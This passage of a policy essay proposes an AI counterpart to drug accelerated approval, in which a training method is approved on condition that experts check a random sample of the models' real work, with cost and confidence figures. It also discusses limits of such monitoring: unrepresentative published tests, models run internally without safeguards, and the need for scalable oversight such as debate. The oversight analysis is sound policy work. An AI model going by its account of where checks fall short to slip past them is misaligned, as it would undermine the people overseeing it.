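An AI version of accelerated approval would have to apply to the training method rather than the model, because a model could be replaced before a long study finished. A confirmatory trial for a cancer drug can take more than six years, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about eleven weeks. A company might be allowed to use a good-enough method in successive models only if experts had already begun checking a random sample of the models' real work. If they checked 3,000 tasks and found no serious fault, the company could be 95% confident that such faults affected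 fewer than about one task in 1,000. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the check would cost $900,000.

The sample would have to come from real use by people and companies, including the company that built the models. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that companies have run models internally without their usual safeguards, and that published tests may not represent how anyone uses them. Even a good sample would reveal only faults that the experts could recognise. To check work beyond their understanding, they would first need debate or another form of scalable oversight, so the check would depend on research that the good-enough method may have displaced.
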